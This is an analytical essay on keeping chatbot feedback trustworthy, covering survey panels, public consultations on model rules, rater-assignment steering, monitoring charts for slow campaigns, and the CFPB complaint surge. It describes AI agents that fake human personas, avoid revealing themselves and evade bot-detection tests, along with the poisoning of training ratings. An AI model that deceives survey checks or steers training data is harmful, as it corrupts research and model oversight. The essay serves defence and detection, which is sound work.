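A panel member may be a program posing as a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete online surveys by itself. It adopts an invented person's age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. When asked to do something few humans can, such as quote the US Constitution exactly, it usually declined.

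Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents, at five cents each, would have reversed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). So few were needed because the race was very close. On the assistant's panel, adding 50 fake members who always answer "dissatisfied" would lower approval from 70% to 67%.

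An attacker would also have to create the accounts and get them selected. Westwood thinks surveys that recruit from random addresses are probably immune. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel, where the company checks devices and tracks each member's behaviour over time. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the program's code.

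*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026) gives estimates for seven platforms. The researchers gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that best separated the two groups. These included checks for unusual typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed at least one of the five. On the online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at MTurk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

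A person who pastes in text can fail too, so these shares are not exact counts of AI agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study, which flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Prolific paid for that study and has not let outside researchers use its detection tool. Both studies still found large differences between platforms.

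One agent in Zhang and Walatka's study was never caught, though its designer knew all the tests and could practise on them. Each survey took the agent 22.5 minutes, cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1, so the researchers consider it too slow and expensive to make money. But someone who wants to change a result doesn't need to make money, and fifty such responses would cost about $310, plus the cost of the accounts.

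Fake respondents can bias survey results about AI in particular. Zhang and Walatka's team asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. MTurk respondents as a whole approved of the practice much more than people surveyed in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the flagged responses.

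Real members may also let a chatbot write their answers. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove they used AI, but a panel about chatbots has good reason to collect explanations by phone or in person.

### What developers have asked the public

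AI developers and their partners have run several large exercises with selected participants. In one, Anthropic (2023) asked Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot by voting on proposed rules or adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which Anthropic condensed into 75 principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on these principles with one trained on the company's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well on language and mathematics. This is good evidence that public input can change a model, although the comparison used models trained for research.

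OpenAI's 2025 consultation led the company to change its written rules. Participants agreed least with the existing rules on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults and more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI did not adopt those changes.

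OpenAI chose the prompts in advance and acknowledges that this shaped the feedback. The 80% agreement between participants and the Model Spec therefore applies only to those prompts, and it also depends on how one AI model interpreted the rules. Participants had no way to raise complaints about other subjects.

In the follow-up, Hitzig and colleagues tested whether criteria written by the original participants could predict which new answers people would prefer. The 685 returning participants and 297 new ones ranked answers to 140 prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria worked about as well for the new participants, so they captured more than the first group's tastes. But a shortened list of about four criteria per prompt often reflected the group's dominant views, which is a problem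 if the aim is to protect a minority.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs recurring surveys and discussions called Global Dialogues. In *Democracy and AI*, it reports that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations, but it names no rule or model that changed as a result. The six rounds in 2025 averaged about 1,700 participants. If a round of that size covered 70 countries evenly, it would include about 24 people from each, too few to say much about any one country.

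The results of these exercises also depend on which answers people can choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferences of people in five countries varied much more than the responses of leading AI models. If all the answers on offer are similar, even a perfectly representative panel can't show that many of its members wanted something else.

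The largest exercise is the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of Americans' hopes and fears about AI. Anthropic (2026) gives a margin of error of 0.6 points nationally, but up to 9.1 points for individual states. Those margins cover only sampling error, and the respondents came from the online panel of the polling company YouGov, so the real error could be larger. The survey did include people who don't use AI, whom a chatbot's rating buttons cannot reach. Anthropic has not linked the results to a specific change in Claude.

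| Exercise | Participants | Selection | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | about 1,000 Americans | roughly representative by age, gender, income and region | one round |
| OpenAI's consultation | about 1,000 people in 19 countries | varied group who could read English | follow-up with some of the same people |
| Global Dialogues | over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries | stratified | six rounds in 2025 |
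| Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues) | 15,000 people in five countries | representative samples | one round |
| Anthropic Public Record | 51,993 Americans | quotas from an online panel | first round published, more planned |

Only Global Dialogues has an established record of repeated rounds. The Collective Intelligence Project planned to add panels in 2026 that follow the same people over time, which would make it easier to tell a change of opinion from a change of participants. OpenAI's follow-up asked people to judge new answers, so it did not measure whether their views had changed. None of the organisers describes randomly selecting people from an assistant's own users, which an operator needs to do to check its ratings.

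### Steering a model with honest judgments

Even a well-chosen panel can produce a biased model if someone controls which member judges which answer. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested this in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, using only honest judgments. The "collector", who assigned the tasks, could not change the judgments, the number of tasks per person, the number of judgments per item or the training method, and had to meet any demographic quotas.

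Suppose Alice and Bob will each judge one chatbot answer. From their past judgments, the collector knows roughly how often each of them calls an answer unsafe.

| | Health answer | Political answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 80% | 20% |
| Bob | 30% | 70% |

The collector can expect 75% of the judgments to be "unsafe" if Alice gets the health answer and Bob the political one, but only 25% if they swap. An audit that only counts participants and judgments can't detect the difference. To shift the result this way, the collector needs to know how a person's judgments vary by subject. Knowing that someone is strict about everything doesn't help, because that person judges the same number of answers under either assignment.

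In the experiments, software predicted each person's judgment of each new item from their past judgments of similar items. It then chose the permitted assignment with the highest predicted total. The researchers used existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items and revealed only the judgments that the assignment selected.

In one dataset, 104 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Each person judged three of 104 training items, and each item received three judgments. The researchers trained a small language model on these judgments and tested it on 146 other items. The model flagged 15.64% of the test items as unsafe when the assignment of people to items ignored past judgments, and 72.37% when the collector chose the assignments. When the researchers divided the same dataset differently, the share rose only from 0% to 5.02%.

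They then compared the collector's assignments with six others that ignored judgments, and added two tests on a larger dataset with 144 people.

| Test | Increase in items flagged unsafe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First split | 63.1 points | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Second split | 5.0 points | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Larger dataset, 3 judgments per person | 8.9 points | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger dataset, 9 judgments per person | 6.1 points | −2.6 to 14.1 |

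The interval in the last row includes zero, so that test does not establish an effect. An earlier comparison with only two other assignments found an effect in the opposite direction (−5.5 points). The large increase for the first split is real, since a different language model also showed a large increase there (37 points), but it isn't typical. These tests show that steering is possible, but not that it will usually quadruple the number of flags.

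The results were steadier for videos of road hazards, which 48 people had rated. Collectors who wanted higher scores raised the model's average by 3.6 points out of 100, and those who wanted lower scores reduced it by 3.5. The gap of about 7 points between the two depended on how much the collector knew. It was 2.3 points with 16 past ratings linked to each person, and 4.9 with 64. When the researchers kept each person's history but shuffled which videos it referred to, the gap almost disappeared.

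As a partial remedy, the researchers set half of the assignments by a rule that ignored judgments and let the collector choose the rest. This reduced the gap from 7.0 to 2.8 points for one type of video model and from 9.0 to 3.5 for another, a fall of about 61% in both. Everyone still did the same amount of work. The researchers tested this only on the videos, so its effect on chatbot safety judgments is unknown.

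Another approach required each person to judge a set number of items from each group of similar content. This narrowed the gap on the videos but had no clear benefit on the chatbot conversations, where the groups did not match the subjects people disagreed about. Adjusting the finished model's scores with a separate set of judgments sometimes removed the effect on its decisions.

All of these tests were simulations, and the paper reports no case in which a company has steered a model this way. The remedy is still easy enough to use as a precaution. If no task needs particular expertise, the operator can assign all of them at random. If some need a doctor or a Polish speaker, it can choose at random among the people who qualify. It should also keep past judgments away from whoever makes the assignments, and record the assignment rule so that an auditor can rerun it.

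### Rare faults and small groups

A randomly chosen panel is a poor way to find rare problems. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a panel of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including anyone affected. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 members. In an assistant with 10 million users, the same fault would affect about 1,000 people. If only 1% of them complain, the open channel receives ten reports, and one good report may be enough to find the cause.

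Operators also learn little about small groups from a random panel. If one user in 200 is blind, a panel of 1,000 will have about five blind members, too few to estimate the views of blind users in general. The operator can draw a separate panel of 300 blind users and weight their answers by blind users' true share of all users when it calculates overall approval. But it must first know that the group exists and needs attention, and it will often learn this from complaints.

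Chatbots affect some people who don't use them. In the Global Dialogues, 13.7% of participants reported knowing someone who had deeply concerning or reality-distorting interactions with AI. A panel drawn only from users would leave out relatives who have seen such a case but don't use the chatbot. An operator concerned about harm to families therefore also needs a sample of the general public and a complaint form that doesn't require an account.

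The open channel can therefore supply the questions, and the panel can estimate how many people share a view. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a similar plan to add real cases to the prompts the company uses to test its models. An operator could draw some of the panel's questions at random from ordinary conversations and others from complaints, after getting users' permission and removing personal details. It should report the two sets separately, because complaints are not a fair sample of the chatbot's answers.

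Suppose users complain that the assistant has become too chatty. The operator asks 1,000 panel members to judge ten answers each, assigned at random from 500 recent ones, so every answer gets 20 judgments. If 15% of the judgments are "too chatty", the complaint is genuine but most people don't share it, and an optional setting may be better than changing the assistant for everyone. If 60% of them are, the default should probably change, even if only a few hundred users ever complained.

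The panel should not have a veto over complaints that someone can check, such as a pharmacist's report that a dose is wrong. If the panel and the open channel differ widely on one subject, the operator should read the conversations before discarding any ratings. The gap may come from a campaign, or from a fault that no panel member encountered.

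## Monitoring a channel that never closes

An operator who looks for campaigns every week, or compares the open channel with a panel every month, repeats the same test for as long as the channel exists. Suppose the weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The organiser of a consultation runs such a test once, after the closing date, and accepts that risk. Over a year of weekly tests, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²), and the operator should expect two or three. Staff who have investigated several false alarms will probably look less carefully at the next alarm, which may be real.

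Dividing a 5% false-alarm allowance among the year's 52 tests would keep the yearly risk of a false alarm at about 5%. But each test would then raise an alarm only after a much larger jump, so a group that shifted the feedback gradually could more easily avoid detection. The operator would also have to start again with a new allowance every year.

### Adding up small differences

Suppose answers about a medicine normally get 20 thumbs-down a day, or 140 a week. After too many false alarms, the operator sets the alert threshold at 174 a week, which chance alone would reach about once in six years. If a group then added 12 thumbs-down a week, the operator would take about five months on average to notice.

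A cumulative-sum chart, which factories have used since the 1950s to notice machines drifting out of adjustment, adds up small differences instead of judging each week separately:

new total = old total + this week's count − 146, or zero if that is negative

The 146 is the usual 140 plus an allowance of 6, half the increase the operator wants to catch. In a normal week the total tends to fall, and it can't go below zero. An alarm goes off when the total passes 48, which also happens by chance about once every six years.

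| Week | Thumbs-down | Running total | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 160 | 17 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 141 | 12 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 158 | 24 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 163 | 41 | 30 |
| 6 | 139 | 34 | 17 |
| 7 | 154 | 42 | 33 |
| 8 | 160 | 56 | 106 |

No week comes near 174, but the running total passes 48 in week eight, about average for a campaign of this size.

The last column shows a running ratio from a test that stays valid whenever the operator chooses to stop. The ratio starts at 1. Each week the operator multiplies it by the probability of that week's count if the average has risen to 152, divided by the probability if the average is still 140. For counts like these, the multiplier is (152/140)^count × e⁻¹². If the average is still 140, the ratio's expected value stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality (1939) the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long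 the test runs and however often staff look. Here the ratio passes 20 in week five.

This test is best for a question with a starting date, such as whether complaints have risen since the last release. But after a quiet year, the ratio would be so close to zero that the same campaign would need more than another year to bring it back to 20. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero, so it is better for permanent monitoring.

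Both methods still produce false alarms when the operator watches many subjects. With 5,000 charts like this one, the operator would get about 15 a week. Raising the limit from 48 to 80 reduces that to about one, but detecting the group then takes about 14 weeks.

The usual level also has to come from an older period, so that a slow campaign can't raise it, but new releases soon make an old average obsolete. An operator who restarted the chart at each of OpenAI's four style changes in early 2026 would never have had eight weeks of data between restarts. A better chart would show the difference between this medicine and similar ones, as a share of conversations, since a change of style should affect them all.

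### Attackers who keep trying

Spam filters learn partly from users' reports, which gives spammers a reason to send false ones. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. The account is evidence that attackers keep trying, but Bursztein doesn't say how far any of the attempts moved the filter.

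Defences also change what attackers do. Bursztein reports that limits on each account and internet address created a market in accounts and addresses, and recommends telling people who probe a system as little as possible, as late as possible. A chatbot's operator can't hide its answers, so a campaigner can ask about the medicine after each release. But if the operator holds ratings back for a random period of two to eight weeks before training, the campaigner will have more trouble working out which attempt had an effect.

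Google's other defences check a new filter when it is released. Developers can compare the new filter's results with the old one's on the same emails, and they can refuse to launch a filter that fails a fixed set of known cases. An AI developer could do the same with questions, looking first at the subjects on which the two versions differ most and then at who supplied the ratings. The fixed set should include obscure subjects, because the attack in Hillel and colleagues' experiments barely changed scores on a general knowledge test. It also needs new cases after every campaign, or it will protect only against earlier campaigns.

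### How a model changes its own raters

Ratings can drift without any attacker if an update drives away the people who dislike it. Suppose 6 million of the imaginary assistant's users like long, chatty answers, 4 million want short ones, and all are equally likely to rate. The operator trains on the ratings, so each release is a little chattier. Each release leaves the first group's satisfaction unchanged, lowers the second group's by five points, and drives away a fifth of the second group.

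| | Before | After two releases | After four releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who like long answers | 6 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| Satisfied among them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Users who want short answers | 4 million | 2.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Satisfied among them | 55% | 45% | 35% |
| Approval shown | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Approval looks stable at 70%, although nobody is happier, 2.4 million people have left, and many of those who stayed like the product less. The ratings describe the remaining users correctly, so weighting them or surveying a fresh panel of current users would give the same result. People who want short answers have fallen from 40% of raters to 21%, so their preferences will have less influence on the next round of training.

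To detect this, the operator has to count the users who leave. It can keep a random 1% of users on an old version for six months, give another random 1% every update, and then compare how many of the original users in each group are still there and still satisfied. An ordinary A/B test lasts days and compares neighbouring versions, so it can miss a loss that builds up over four releases. Safety fixes would still have to go to everyone, which makes the comparison less clean.

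### A surge that was not simply an attack

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit reporting agencies, with no closing date. It received 1,657,600 complaints in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). It sent almost 5.4 million complaints to companies between January and September 2026, according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026).

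These totals count complaints, not people. About 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or similar reports, and one person can complain about up to four companies in a single session. An error that appears at all three national credit agencies can therefore produce three complaints.

Many people now use AI to help write their complaints. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 687,241 complaints to the CFPB. They estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 15.3% of the text by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. Their method gave 1.5% for the period before ChatGPT, when the true figure must have been close to zero. By late 2024 the share was 19.9% in areas with fewer graduates and 17.4% in areas with more, so AI may be helping people who find a formal letter hard to write.

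But help with writing can't explain most of the increase in 2024. If 17.7% of that year's complaints were AI-assisted and none of those would have been filed without AI, the remaining 2.6 million would still exceed the 2023 total by nearly a million. The CFPB also blames companies that charge people to repair their credit records, influencers who tell their followers to complain, and AI agents that file complaints for users. *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a post on the blog Frank on Fraud, attributes 43% of all the complaint texts the CFPB has published to templates, though people with real errors on their credit reports may use templates too.

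Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) found good-faith surges beyond this one case. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, they collected 84 surges at public services in 11 countries that officials or reputable outside sources had linked to AI. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, and in nearly all of them people used AI to write text that they then submitted themselves. Some German social courts, for example, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. The researchers selected only surges that had already been linked to AI, and they do not claim to show how much of any surge AI caused.

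Companies told the CFPB that they suspected fraud in 469,800 of the 2025 complaints, about 8% of those they received. One credit agency flagged more than 90% of these. Its two large rivals handle the same kind of complaint, so the figure probably reflects that agency's practice more than the amount of fraud. The CFPB found that companies were using such categories differently. An AI company that decides which complaints about its own model are fraudulent has a similar conflict of interest.

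In February 2026 the CFPB added warnings telling people to dispute credit errors with the credit agency first. It has since begun checking the email address and mobile number of anyone who opens an account, and plans to check postal addresses. In NCLC's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026), consumer advocates objected to the warnings, and National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reports fears that they will mostly deter older and low-income people with legitimate complaints. Schmitz and colleagues consider barriers the fastest remedy for a surge but agree that they disproportionately deter vulnerable people. In one of their cases, Japanese authorities blocked certain internet addresses from submitting to an energy policy consultation, which can also shut out honest people who share an address.

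An operator with more complaints than its staff can read could pick out the urgent ones and read a random sample of the rest. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes a similar method at the British Academy, which chooses partly at random among applicants who score above a cutoff. A sample is enough to find common faults, and fixing a fault helps everyone who reported it.

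### Records and privacy

To be able to remove a rating from later training, the operator needs to store:

- the date, the subject and the direction of the thumb
- the version of the model that wrote the answer
- a code for the account
- any decision to filter the rating out, with the reason
- the training runs that used it

It should also keep old versions of its filters and aggregation rule, because nobody can reproduce an earlier result without them.

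Records that help an operator detect a slow campaign can also expose users' private lives. A list of the subjects someone has rated over a year may point to an illness or a divorce, even if the operator has deleted every conversation. Removing all links to the user, as Anthropic does, protects privacy better, but it hides slow campaigns and prevents the operator from restoring the ratings of someone it excluded by mistake.

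One compromise is to give each account a random code that the operator uses only for feedback. A separate team keeps the list connecting codes to accounts and logs every use of it. The people who train the model never see the list. Weekly totals don't need codes, so the operator can keep them indefinitely.

Deciding how long to keep the codes is hard. If half of all ratings pass the filters, the group that adds twelve thumbs-down a week needs 33 weeks to get 200 of them into a growing training set. Keeping the codes for a year would cover that whole period, while deleting them after three months would hide most of it. But a year of linked records on every user is hard to justify when a campaign may never happen. The operator can hold fewer records by keeping codes for a year only on ratings that reached training and deleting the others after three months.

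### When to pause, exclude or restore

An operator should decide how to respond to an alarm before the first one goes off, since people under pressure tend to delay or overreact. Responses that are easier to reverse need less evidence.

| Step | What should trigger it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training on one subject's ratings | One alarm from the running total | Use the ratings in the next training run |
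| Exclude particular accounts' ratings | A second, independent sign, confirmed by a person | Restore them after an appeal |
| Restore the previous model | Clearly worse answers on fixed tests | Release the corrected version |

Pausing one subject does little harm, because the model keeps what it has already learned about it. The pause should still end after a set time, such as four weeks, unless someone finds a reason to extend it. Otherwise a company that wanted the operator to ignore complaints about its medicine could trigger an indefinite pause by staging a clumsy campaign against itself. Bursztein saw attackers do something similar at Google, promoting other people's legitimate content so that Google would punish the owners. Staff should therefore keep reading complaints about the subject during the pause.

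The operator should decide whether to restore an earlier model by looking at the current model's answers, not its approval rate. The operator also needs to keep the previous version ready and name someone who can order the change on a weekend. Restoring a model leaves the campaign's ratings in storage, and the next version will learn from them unless someone removes them.

### Appeals, publication and outside checks

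When an operator discards someone's thumbs-down, that person normally never finds out. The operator should tell account holders the subjects and dates of the ratings it excluded, without explaining exactly how it detected them, and should let account holders reply before the next training run. Someone who did not make the original decision should judge the appeal. For example, a nurse whose colleagues rate answers about the same medicines should be able to explain the overlap without sending a passport.

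An operator cannot tell how often it is wrong from appeals alone. Suppose it excludes 200 accounts, 20 of them appeal, and 15 of those appeals succeed. If it also reviews 50 of the 180 accounts that did not appeal and finds five mistakes, it can estimate that there are 18 mistakes among all 180. That makes about 33 mistakes in total, or one in six exclusions, compared with three in four among the accounts that appealed.

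A quarterly report could give the number of people who rated, the weight of their ratings in training, the subjects paused, the accounts excluded and the results of appeals. Publishing it a few months late would keep campaigners from using it to adjust their methods, and the operator can keep the alarm limits secret. It should also leave out figures so small that they could identify someone.

The CFPB has moved the other way, announcing on 14 August 2026 that it would stop publishing the text of complaints. It said that publishing them had minimal benefit and could mislead readers and unnecessarily harm companies' reputations (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations*, 2026). Both the estimate of AI-assisted writing and the count of templates relied on those texts, so outsiders will no longer be able to repeat either for new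 complaints. Rated chatbot conversations are too private to publish, but an operator could let approved researchers study them on its own computers.

An outside auditor should be able to choose its own sample of excluded ratings and rerun the calculation that produced the published score. To do this, it needs a right to those records, granted in advance. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, asked the CFPB routine questions about the reliability of its complaint data, the bureau referred it to public information, so the auditors had to work from published reports. They judged the data reliable enough to describe trends in the number and types of complaints sent to companies, which is much weaker than finding that the complaints reflect consumers' experience.

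Common standards for this work may come from public consultations. On 26 October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, asked for comments on how agencies process public comments, a request that Marcum and Paine highlighted. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the project covers how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, and how they use contractors and AI tools to do so. Its recommendations may help an AI company handle written comments. They are unlikely to settle how the company should monitor continuous ratings, because the project concerns proposed rules, where commenting normally ends on a fixed date.
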